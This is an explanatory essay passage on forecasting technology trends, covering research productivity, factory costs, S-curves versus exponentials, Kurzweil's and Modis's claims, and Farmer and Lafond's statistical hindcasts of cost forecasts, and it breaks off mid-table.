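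If the even split holds for a modern product, its cost would keep falling after its market stopped growing, but the halving time would eventually double, for example from 8 years to 16. Some technologies may not get cheaper even at that slower rate. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) criticises the usual method because it treats cumulative production as a stand-in for every cause of falling costs, and points out that nuclear reactors have become more expensive as the world has built more of them.

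### Research effort and factory costs

Time by itself doesn't improve anything, so the wartime time trend must partly reflect work done elsewhere. In chips, much of that work is research, and the industry has needed more and more of it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers in chipmaking, they divided the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

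By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts grew about 35% a year throughout, so by 2014 each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Research productivity fell 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts as relevant, and alternative industry-wide measures give factors from 8 to 26. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up that used the same method and found a similar decline outside the United States.

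Transistor counts rose partly because chips got larger, but this doesn't affect the factor of 18, which requires only that the growth rate stayed constant. If growth has slowed, as recent chip generations suggest, productivity has fallen by more than that factor.

Bloom and colleagues fit the decline with a simple equation. Let A be the level of the technology and S the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = α · S · A^(−β)

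The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as A rises, and α is a constant. For A's growth rate to stay constant, S must grow in step with A^β, so A can grow only at the growth rate of S divided by β. For chips, research productivity falls about 7% a year while A grows 35%, so β is about 0.2. For the US economy, β is 3.4. Progress in chips therefore gets harder unusually slowly for each percentage gain. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because the industry made so many gains, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that it was willing to pay for them because so many other industries use chips.

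The equation also implies that if the inputs stopped growing and S stayed constant, the growth rate after t years would be 0.35/(1 + 0.07t). The doubling time would start at two years, reach four after 14 years and pass six after 30. Progress would continue for decades, but more and more slowly. In the first 20 years, A would grow about 80-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold on the old trend, so a forecast that assumed a constant doubling time would be nearly four doublings too high.

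Research effort can't grow 7% a year forever. If the workforce grows 1% a year, the share of workers doing this research doubles every 12 years. An industry that starts with one worker in 10,000 could continue for about 80 years before it needed one in 100, so it need not run out of people soon. Companies are more likely to stop increasing their research because the next doubling no longer earns back its cost. AI could also add research effort without adding people.

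The cost of factories is a more immediate constraint. According to a rule of thumb named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, or grows 19% a year. In 2022 Intel announced that it would spend more than $20 billion on two factories in Ohio. If the industry's sales grow 7% a year, the cost of a factory as a share of those sales doubles every six or seven years. Fewer companies can then afford one, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips with the newest processes compared in the previous section.

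Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive, provided the number of transistors each factory makes grows faster than its cost. If transistor area halves every 2.9 years, a factory that processes the same number of wafers makes about 120 times as many transistors after 20 years, while by Rock's rule it costs 32 times as much. The factory cost per transistor then halves every ten years. But if a new process adds only 15% to density, as TSMC's N2 does, and arrives three years after the last one, the factory costs 68% more by Rock's rule, and the factory cost per transistor rises by nearly half. Chipmakers can therefore lose the incentive to pay for the next step while it is still physically possible to shrink transistors.

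### When a forecast becomes a schedule

Companies may also have spent these growing sums because they had a forecast of when the next generation was due. Bloom and colleagues note that people in the industry often treat the doubling of transistor density as a research target. A supplier of finer lithography machines gains little if the light-sensitive coatings and inspection tools for the same generation arrive two years later. The joint industry roadmap, the ITRS, gave all these suppliers a common date. A company that expected its rivals to meet the date had to spend enough to meet it too, and its spending gave those rivals the same reason to spend.

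The area of a chip feature halved at nearly the same pace between 1959 and 1975 as it has since 1971, but the American chip industry didn't draw up its first national roadmap until the early 1990s. This suggests that roadmaps organised a trend that already existed. The industry may still have followed an informal target, since Moore published his first forecast in 1965 and competitors could read it.

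Forecasts that turned out wrong are better evidence, because a self-fulfilling forecast should pull the industry towards the wrong number. Two such forecasts did not set the pace by being published. Moore forecast in 1975 that annual doubling would continue for five more years, but the industry fell short almost at once. The ITRS projected a three-year cycle in 2003, but Intel, the industry's leading company, continued to introduce a new process about every two years for the rest of the decade.

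Delays offer another test. If companies share a calendar, one that falls behind should spend more on research until it is back on the original trend line. If the trend has no target, progress should resume at the old rate without making up the lost time. Spending records could distinguish the two cases. Comparing deviations from the trend before and after the first roadmap would also help, because a target with dates should make them smaller.

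A steady pace doesn't require a formal plan, since some technologies improved steadily for centuries without a roadmap. The daily error of the best mechanical clocks fell from about half an hour in the 14th century to 15 thousandths of a second in 1904. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, found that their accuracy doubled about every 31 years over more than five centuries.

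### Working lifetimes

Lienhard nevertheless explained the steady pace by expectations. In his model, engineers and their customers get used to a certain percentage improvement in a device over one working lifetime, which he took to be 30 years. They neither demand nor accept more than that. If quality Q is multiplied by n in each lifetime, then

Q(t) = Q₀ · n^(t/30)

and the doubling time is 30 · ln 2 / ln n years. A value of n = 2 gives a doubling time of 30 years, and n = 1,000 gives three. Lienhard fitted n to 14 technologies, and the doubling times below follow from his values:

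| Technology and measure | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 31 years |
| Steam power, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 23 years |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 34 years |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10-fold | 9 years |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 3 years |
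| Integrated circuits, components | 1959–1976 | 2-billion-fold | 1 year |

Lienhard found that each technology kept its own rate of improvement once people were seriously trying to improve it. Land vehicles, for example, continued to double in speed every 34 years even after aircraft had overtaken them. He also found that technologies that began after the 1830s improved faster the later they started. He attributed this to the rise of organised research and to engineers coming to expect faster progress as they saw more of it.

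The first pattern comes partly from the choice of data. Lienhard included only technologies that people were motivated to improve and that were limited only by ingenuity. When the efficiency of steam engines levelled off after about 1850, he classed the technology as complete and left the later years out of the fit. Balloons made little progress in altitude for more than a century, and he treated that as a physical limit. Leaving out periods when progress stalled makes stalls look rare, so forecasters can't use these data to estimate how long a steady rate is likely to last.

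The second pattern failed as a forecast. Extended to 1979, it implied that newly invented devices would improve by a factor of 2.7 every eight months, or 5 million in a decade. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports measured rates for 28 fields, ranging from 3% to 65% a year. Even the fastest is less than half the rate that Lienhard's line predicted for new inventions. A technology's starting date therefore explains little about its pace today. Lienhard's n describes the differences between fields but doesn't explain them, and the explanation has to come from how the technologies are built.

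### How connected parts slow improvement

McNerney and colleagues traced the pace of improvement to the number of parts that an engineer has to change at once. Their model describes a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components in total, including itself. Improvement then proceeds by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
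3. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

With d = 1 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new version beats the current cost c with probability c, and a success cuts the cost by c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2. Each success makes the next one rarer and smaller, and the cost falls in proportion to one over the number of attempts. When d components are linked, their new costs have to be low together, so halving the cost makes the next success half as likely if d = 1 but only an eighth as likely if d = 3.

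In general, the cost falls as the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. This has the form of Wright's law with w = 1/(γd), and it gives the typical 20% cut per doubling when γd is 3. The halving time is steady only if the total number of attempts grows exponentially, and it then equals γd times the doubling time of the attempts. If attempts grow 30% a year, costs halve in about 2.6 years when γd is 1, 8 years when it is 3 and 16 years when it is 6. Two industries whose attempts grow equally fast can therefore have halving times that differ sixfold.

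The long-run rate depends on the worst-connected component, not on the number of components. Components that improve quickly soon account for little of the total cost, and the slowest one eventually accounts for most of it. McNerney and colleagues simulated products with seven components, running each design 50,000 times. When four components were equally slow, the total cost fell fairly smoothly. When one component was much slower than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. A smooth past trend may therefore mean that a technology has many comparable sources of improvement.

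Something similar happened to coal-fired electricity, although its bottleneck was a raw material. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reports that the efficiency of American plants rose more than tenfold in 80 years and that construction costs fell until 1970, while the price of coal fluctuated without any long-term trend. As the other costs fell, coal made up more of the total. Better plant construction could lower the price of electricity for a while, but not below the cost of the coal.

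The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that engineers try changes at random, learn nothing from earlier failures, and never give the product a new architecture. Measuring γ separately is also difficult, so we can't easily tell whether an industry improves slowly because its parts are tightly connected or because its problems are hard. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing each technology's record of improvement with the design charts that engineers already draw to show which parts affect which.

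Basnet and Magee built on this model to explain exponential improvement over time. They assume a common pool of technical ideas that combine to form new ones. If each idea takes part in one attempted combination a year and a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool grows about 12% a year. A fixed set of basic ideas would eventually run out of combinations (ten ideas allow only 1,023), so the model also needs science to supply new basic ideas. In simulations that began with five basic ideas and gained new ones slowly, growth averaged about 4% a year and repeatedly stalled.

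Every field draws on the same pool, but fields differ in how well they can use it. Basnet and Magee's formula for the improvement rate of a field is

rate = K · A / d

where K is the growth rate of the pool, d is again the number of components that one change affects, and A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size. Making an engine 10% larger improves its power for each litre of volume by 10% at most. Making a chip's features 10% smaller allows over 33% more computation per second in the same volume, because the transistors switch faster and more of them fit. So A is about 1 for an engine and at least 3 for a chip. With K at 12%, a field with A = 3 and d = 1 improves 35% a year, and one with A = 1 and d = 4 improves 3%.

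With these values, modest differences in design could produce most of the observed spread, but this doesn't test the formula. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and A accounts for a factor of three or four. Interactions would have to explain the rest, and the direct evidence on interactions is confusing. Basnet and Magee cite a test with patent data as support, but they describe the correlation between d and the improvement rate as positive, and their formula requires it to be negative.

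They also cite earlier work by Benson and Magee, who found no link across the 28 fields between the pace of improvement and the number of patents. This is compatible with the 18-fold rise in chip research, because extra research can be necessary to maintain the pace within one field even if differences in research don't explain why one field is faster than another. Basnet and Magee's own model also depends on rising effort, since its exponential growth would stop if inventors didn't attempt more combinations every year as the pool grows.

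The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee use, gives a physical reason why parts interact more in some technologies than in others. A machine that carries power needs parts that match one another and has to get rid of side effects such as waste heat. A chip mainly processes information, so designers can change one part with less effect on the others. By that reasoning, chips lost some of their advantage around 2005. Once voltages stopped falling, packing transistors more densely also created problems for cooling and clock speed, and designers had to solve them together. In McNerney and colleagues' model, improvement slows when parts interact more, even if research effort keeps growing at the same rate.

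## Telling an exponential from other curves

The causes of a steady pace can weaken, so forecasters want to detect a change early. They usually check by plotting the quantity on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, so an exponential is a straight line. But several other curves also look straight on such a plot for a long time, and they give very different forecasts.

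R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that a line accounts for, and it doesn't separate exponentials from other curves. If a quantity has grown ten-billion-fold at an even pace, a line with an R² of 0.99 still misses the typical point by a factor of two, which is enough to hide a gentle bend. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, criticises Kurzweil for calling the growth of US GDP exponential because of a correlation close to one. An S-curve fitted the same data about three times better by a stricter test, which adds up the squared errors.

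### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. Its equation is

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the level reached so far, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate at the very start. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate at any later point, k(1 − y/L), and so the doubling time is ln 2 / [k(1 − y/L)]. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exactly exponential. (For a falling cost, let y be the amount that a fixed sum buys. A ceiling on y is then a floor under the cost.)

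At 10% of the ceiling the growth rate is 0.9k, so the doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start. Yet the quantity can grow only tenfold more, which is 3.3 doublings. Suppose the doubling time was originally two years:

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Time this doubling takes |
|---|---|
| 1.25% to 2.5% | 2.04 years |
| 2.5% to 5% | 2.07 years |
| 5% to 10% | 2.16 years |
| 10% to 20% | 2.34 years |
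| 20% to 40% | 2.83 years |
| 40% to 80% | 5.17 years |

The first three doubling times differ by about six weeks, which most people would attribute to chance. A forecaster who assumes the third doubling time will hold expects three more doublings in 6.5 years. Those doublings actually take 10.3 years, and the quantity never doubles again.

Modis calculates how far an S-curve falls below the exponential it started on. The exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − y/L), where y is the S-curve's current value and L is its ceiling, so the gap is 11% when the S-curve is at 10% of its ceiling and 15% when it is at 13%. He thinks most people would notice a gap of 15%. But this assumes they know the original exponential. In practice they have to fit one to the same data, and the fit partly adjusts to the slowdown, which makes the gap look smaller. In Modis's own example, the total oil produced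 in the United States since 1859, an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve until 1951. By then the total had reached about 20% of its fitted ceiling, so only 2.3 doublings remained after more than 90 years of apparently exponential growth.

### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

The ceiling L is hard to estimate by fitting a logistic curve to early data, because it affects those data very little. If a quantity started out growing 35% a year and its ceiling is ten times the present level, its growth rate has fallen by about 1.8 percentage points over the latest doubling. If the ceiling is a hundred times the present level, the rate has fallen by about 0.2 points. Ordinary year-to-year scatter easily hides the difference.

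In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) simulated the problem. They took five measurements from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They made the task easier by ruling out any ceiling above 2 from the start. They caution that the estimate from a single run is far less certain than the average.

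Better measurements would not always help, because growth may not slow in the way the logistic equation assumes. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows at exactly the rate k until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. Before then, the data are identical for every possible ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements can't show which ceiling is correct. A logistic curve fitted to such data still gives a value for L, but that value comes from the choice of formula.

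Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible, especially when the data are noisy, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that before the midpoint of the curve, the fitted ceiling tends towards twice the present level. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

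Solar power is an engineering example. Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to the world's generating capacity up to 2015, when it had 229 gigawatts (GW) of solar and 433 GW of wind. Their 95% interval for maximum solar capacity was 314 to 397 GW. They expected wind and solar together to level off around 2030 at 1,600 GW, or at 1,800 GW in their most optimistic case. IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) gives 2,397 GW of solar and 1,291 GW of wind at the end of 2025, together about twice the most optimistic forecast. According to PV Tech's *IRENA*, the world added 510 GW of solar in 2025 alone, more than the 2017 paper's upper limit for total solar capacity.

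Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, had already shown that the data didn't justify a ceiling. Hansen and colleagues had fitted the raw figures, so the few large values at the end dominated the result. When Rypdal fitted the logarithms of solar consumption instead, the fit kept improving as he raised the ceiling and was best with no ceiling. Hansen and colleagues had also found a statistically significant fall in the growth rate of wind power, but Rypdal replied that deviations from the trend lasted about four years, so 19 yearly changes amounted to only about five independent observations.

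A plain exponential would have been wrong too, though by less. Hansen and colleagues estimated solar's exponential growth rate at 0.30 to 0.35 a year, which would have taken capacity from 229 GW to between 4,600 and 7,600 GW by 2025. The actual rate averaged 0.23, so the doubling time lengthened from a little over two years to about three. They were right that growth would slow, but a slowdown doesn't mean a ceiling is near. Rypdal suggested a power law, in which the growth rate falls in inverse proportion to time elapsed and the quantity keeps growing without limit.

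S-curves predict ceilings better once a technology has passed its midpoint. Hansen and colleagues refitted nuclear power and European hydropower using only data from before 1985, and the predicted ceilings were within 20% of the levels eventually reached. But they estimate that both technologies had already passed their midpoints by then, hydropower in the late 1960s and nuclear power in about 1982. An S-curve can therefore be used to estimate a ceiling that growth is already approaching, but it gives little early warning. The same applies to sigmoids fitted to AI progress.

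### Trends that sped up

Some trends have grown faster than exponentially over a century or more. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales tested six of them in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). The measures were storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, and the same three capabilities relative to cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The technologies range from punch cards to optical discs, from single cables to optical ones, and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

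Koh and Magee, who compiled the data, had fitted a constant growth rate to each series. Their method assumed that the logarithm of performance follows a straight line and that the errors are independent of one another. Nagy and colleagues found that both assumptions failed, so they used a more flexible curve based on the Box-Cox transformation:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The parameters α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). A positive λ gives slower growth than that, and a negative λ gives faster growth. The growth rate at time t is β/(1 + λ(α + βt)), so the doubling time is

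T(t) = ln 2 · (1 + λ(α + βt)) / β

The doubling time is a straight line in t with slope λ ln 2. If λ is −0.1, the doubling time gets 0.07 years shorter every year. A quantity that now doubles every two years would then reach a doubling time of zero in 29 years, when the formula gives an infinite value. This kind of curve is a hyperbola. The model also allowed errors close together in time to be correlated, so that a run of good years didn't count as several separate pieces of evidence.

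The team rejected the constant-rate exponential in all six series because λ was negative and statistically significant. The dates at which the curves became infinite were too uncertain to use. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue that a hyperbola shows that the trend has to break before such a date, so they don't read the date as a forecast of infinite performance. Their example is a hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which became infinite on 13 November 2026. Falling fertility had slowed population growth below the curve's rate long before that date.

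At least one other curve besides the hyperbola also beat the exponential. The team compared four curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rises with a closer fit and falls with each extra parameter.

| Curve | Parameters | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Constant | Rejected in all six series |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Falls in a straight line to zero | Beat the double exponential in four of six |
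| Double exponential | 5 | Shrinks by a fixed percentage each year | Third overall |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Constant, then constant at a new value | Beat the hyperbola in five of six |

The scores were too close to rank the last three curves confidently. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data but differ greatly a few decades later. Nagy and colleagues warned that how well a curve fits the data used to produce it is an unreliable guide to how well it will forecast. They expected the two-piece exponential to forecast badly despite its good score, because a trend that has broken once can break again. They also thought the double exponential might predict best.

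The acceleration did not continue in later data. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber extended part of Koh and Magee's data and found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. The price of disk storage had fallen steadily for about 30 years, but it rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, and then stayed fairly flat. Memory chip capacity, which was not among the six series, had quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Rik Blok, who recorded component prices until 2021 for *Trends in Computing*, describes a "dramatic slowdown" by the end of that period.

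So the cost of storage departed from all three faster curves, and the cost of computation kept a constant pace at best. The acceleration before 2011 was still real. The hyperbola implied a break, and a supporter could say that this slowdown is it, but the curve gave no usable date for the break, so almost any later slowdown would have fit.

### A chain of S-curves

A trend can also continue after each technology behind it reaches its limit. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He explained this as a series of S-curves, one for each technology: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. By the time one curve levels off, a better technology's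 curve has begun to rise.

If each new technology in such a chain takes over after D years and has a ceiling R times as high as the last one's, the chain's average doubling time is D / log₂R. With a new technology every ten years and ceilings 32 times as high, this is two years. On a logarithmic plot that covers a century, the small steps look like one straight line. If the next ceiling is only eight times as high, the average doubling time over that step rises to 3.3 years. If the ceiling is 32 times as high but the successor arrives ten years late, it rises to four. Data from the current technology don't show when the next one will take over or how high its ceiling will be.

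Kurzweil assumes that successor technologies will appear. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he argues that pressure to find a successor grows as a technology's limits become apparent, and he cites dozens of projects on three-dimensional circuits. Pressure gives engineers a reason to search, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find something better in time. He also concedes that transport is "resting at the top of an S-curve", and explains that communication now meets much of the need for travel. Even if that explanation is right, transport shows that a field can fail to produce a successor, and he identified this case only after it had happened.

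Kurzweil's dates provide a partial test. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Transistors have since shrunk more slowly, yet the newest processors of 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits. This delay matters more than it would for a plain exponential, because Kurzweil forecast a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. In the formula he fitted to the twentieth century, it falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. Even if computing had kept doubling every 1.2 years from 2000 to 2025, it would have ended more than tenfold below that curve.

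Modis makes the opposite assumption, that the chain itself follows a larger S-curve. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. Both had an obvious end, since there are only so many stable elements and so many places in Italy that need a railway. The ceiling for computing is much harder to know. Modis fitted an S-curve to transistors per microprocessor by requiring it to level off by the late 2020s. His chart stops at 10 billion transistors, a level that later processors passed. Because he assumed the end date, his curve was no better evidence of a ceiling than Kurzweil's was of a successor technology.

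### Choices that bend a trend

A forecaster's choice of where the data start can determine which curve fits best. The economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the growth of computing speed around the Second World War, so growth appears to accelerate in data that start in the nineteenth century but has a nearly constant rate in data that start after the break. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and got a ceiling below 10 billion people. When he started at the time of Christ instead, using figures for every 50 years, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion.

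Including only record-holders also affects the shape of the curve. Following Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues kept a data point only if no earlier machine had matched its performance, so they didn't need to find data on lesser machines. But a series of records can't fall, and a period without progress adds no points to it. If a field sets a record and then stalls for ten years, the series ends at the record, and a line fitted to it still slopes upwards.

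The choice of measure also matters, since clock speed stalled while transistor counts kept growing. Kurzweil prefers computation per dollar, which is sensible because buyers care about it. But someone who picks a measure after seeing which ones have stalled will nearly always find one whose trend has continued. Kurzweil's projection also changes measure in 2000, when it starts counting the simpler calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. He estimates that this change brings the forecast dates forward by about six years.

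Sometimes people disagree because they use the word "exponential" differently. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the exponential trends in computing, Kurzweil answered that in 1967 he had used a computer that cost millions of dollars, and that he could now buy one 4,000 times as fast for $2,000. Rieber points out that Tuomi had never denied that computers improved enormously. Tuomi used "exponential" to mean growth at a constant rate, and comparing two machines gives the average rate but doesn't show whether it was constant.

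The choice of which trends to examine is the hardest to correct for. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether such trends can predict anything or whether people are connecting arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil replied that his graphs became clearer as he added more points, which answers doubts about the points within each graph but not about how he chose the graphs. A discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* repeats the complaint that he left out technologies that broke his law, and one reader objects that the complaint is of little use without specific cases. Rieber's figures for memory chips and disks provide some specific cases.

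Suppose 64 technologies are improving steadily, and each has an even chance of stalling in any decade. After 40 years, about four are still on trend. These four will have the straightest lines and be the ones people write about, yet each still has an even chance of stalling in the next decade. Nobody could estimate that chance from the four survivors' records alone, because the estimate also requires knowing how many others stalled and when.

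## How accurate past extrapolations have been

Measuring how often extrapolation fails requires a large collection of trends, not just the few that survived. In a test called a hindcast, researchers extend each trend from a past date, using only the data available then, and compare the result with what followed. The forecast lead is the number of years between the date a forecast is made and the date it is about.

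Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran 6,391 hindcasts of technology costs. Of the 66 technologies they had cost records for, including transistors and beer, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Each hindcast used six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes. They forecast from every possible starting year to every later year up to 20 years ahead.

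Of the 53 technologies in the collection, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. The longest record, 79 years of American milk production, supplies 1,270 of the forecasts, about a fifth. The main results did not change when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight, or when they repeatedly removed half of the technologies at random.

### Why errors accumulate

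Farmer and Lafond treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and n is a random shock. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks, a measure of their typical size. The equation has no term that reverses a shock, so each shock affects every later cost.

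The older method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats each departure from the line as temporary. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of solar modules 20% above trend. Under the fitted line, the price returns to trend the next year. Under the random walk, all later prices are 20% higher than they would have been, and a module whose price falls 10% a year reaches any given threshold almost two years later. The choice of method therefore affects how fast errors are expected to grow. If a forecaster knew the true rate of progress exactly, a forecast from the fitted line would be as accurate after 20 years as after one. Under the random walk, the typical error after 20 years would be √20, or about 4.5, times the error after one.

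Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than fitted lines, especially over short leads. Nagy and colleagues had used fitted lines in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, partly because the errors were more stable. More expensive materials had recently pushed solar prices above the fitted line, so their solar forecast begins with a sharp one-year drop back to it.

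A random-walk forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the data, because the costs in between cancel out. An unusual first or last year can therefore distort the estimated rate.

### The error formula

Let τ be the forecast lead in years and m the number of yearly changes in the data. The error has two sources:

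1. Over τ years, τ independent shocks add up. Each has variance K², so together they contribute K²τ.
2. The forecaster estimates the drift from m noisy changes, so the estimate has variance K²/m. An error in the drift recurs every year, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². This contributes K²τ²/m.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore K²A, with

A = τ + τ²/m

Shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the lead is as long as the period the data cover. At shorter leads the shocks contribute more, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the lead. At longer leads the uncertainty about the drift contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the lead.

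This basic formula needs two corrections. The first is for small samples, because a forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, and a few quiet years can make a technology look steadier than it is. This correction doubles the expected squared error when there are five yearly changes to learn from, but adds only 6% when there are 37. The second is for autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad, which makes shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond needed a correlation strong enough to nearly double the variance for forecasts far ahead, which makes the typical error about 40% larger.

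They set the strength of that correlation to match the forecast errors themselves. Averaging the values estimated from individual technologies gave a much weaker correlation, which a statistical test rejected. They acknowledge that most of the records are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. Even so, with a single adjustable number for all 53 technologies, the model reproduced how errors grew for forecasts made one to 20 years ahead, which a wrong model could easily have failed to do.

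The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but there were fewer data to test this. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one 20-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If rates of progress changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

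### A ten-year forecast for transistors

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a volatility of 0.24, over 37 yearly changes. A drift of −0.50 cuts the cost by 39% a year and halves it every 1.4 years. A forecast for ten years ahead then works as follows:

1. The logarithm falls by 10 × 0.50 = 5, so the expected cost is lower by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.
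2. A = 10 + 10²/37 = 12.7.
3. One standard deviation is 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.855, which is a factor of about 2.35 in cost.
4. Dividing 0.855 by the yearly fall of 0.50 converts it into time, about 1.7 years.

Transistor costs have about a two-in-three chance of falling by a factor of between 63 and 350 over ten years. The date when they reach a given level is therefore fairly predictable. The chance that transistors are at least 148 times cheaper is about 9% after eight years, 50% after ten and 85% after twelve. Allowing for autocorrelation raises the standard deviation to a factor of 3.2 in cost, or 2.3 years in the date.

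If the forecaster has only five yearly changes, A rises to 10 + 10²/5 = 30. One standard deviation becomes a factor of 3.7 in cost and 2.6 years in the date, and the small-sample correction increases these to about 6.4 and 3.7 years. Two thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the drift, compared with about a fifth when the forecaster had 37 changes. A longer record greatly reduces this part of the variance at first, but it doesn't reduce the part that comes from future shocks.

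### Why fast trends don't give much sharper dates

If two technologies were equally volatile and one improved ten times as fast, its date would be ten times as precise, because the conversion into time divides by the drift. In practice, fast technologies are also more volatile. The table applies the basic formula to five technologies, ten years ahead. The parameters come from Farmer and Lafond, except those for geothermal power, which come from Lafond and colleagues.

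| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Volatility | Yearly changes in the data | One standard deviation in cost | One standard deviation in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 35-fold | 4.2 years |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 2.35-fold | 1.7 years |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 3.9-fold | 3.0 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 1.7-fold | 5.4 years |
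| Geothermal electricity | 0.049 | 0.022 | 25 | 1.09-fold | 1.7 years |

Predicted dates for geothermal electricity are as precise as those for transistors, even though it improved a tenth as fast, because its costs fell so smoothly. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest of all, but its predicted date is uncertain by more than four years.

Across all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation K = 0.02 + 0.76|μ|, which accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. Dividing by |μ| gives the uncertainty in the date, apart from the factor √A:

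K/|μ| = 0.76 + 0.02/|μ|

In a line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data, the ratio of yearly noise to yearly improvement is 1.16 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year and 0.80 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50. Improving ten times as fast therefore reduces the uncertainty about an arrival date a given number of years away by about 30%. The reduction would be 90% if faster technologies were not also noisier. A second curve fitted to the same data gives a reduction of nearly half. Fast trends also reach a given threshold sooner, so the forecast doesn't have to look as far ahead. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect faster technologies to be noisier. They suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

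### Forecasting from the date or from production

A forecaster can extrapolate cost against time or, as in Wright's law, against cumulative production. Many researchers call the first method Moore's law, whatever the technology. Nagy and colleagues compared these two methods and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of records. They refitted each formula at every past date and compared its forecasts with later costs.

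| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
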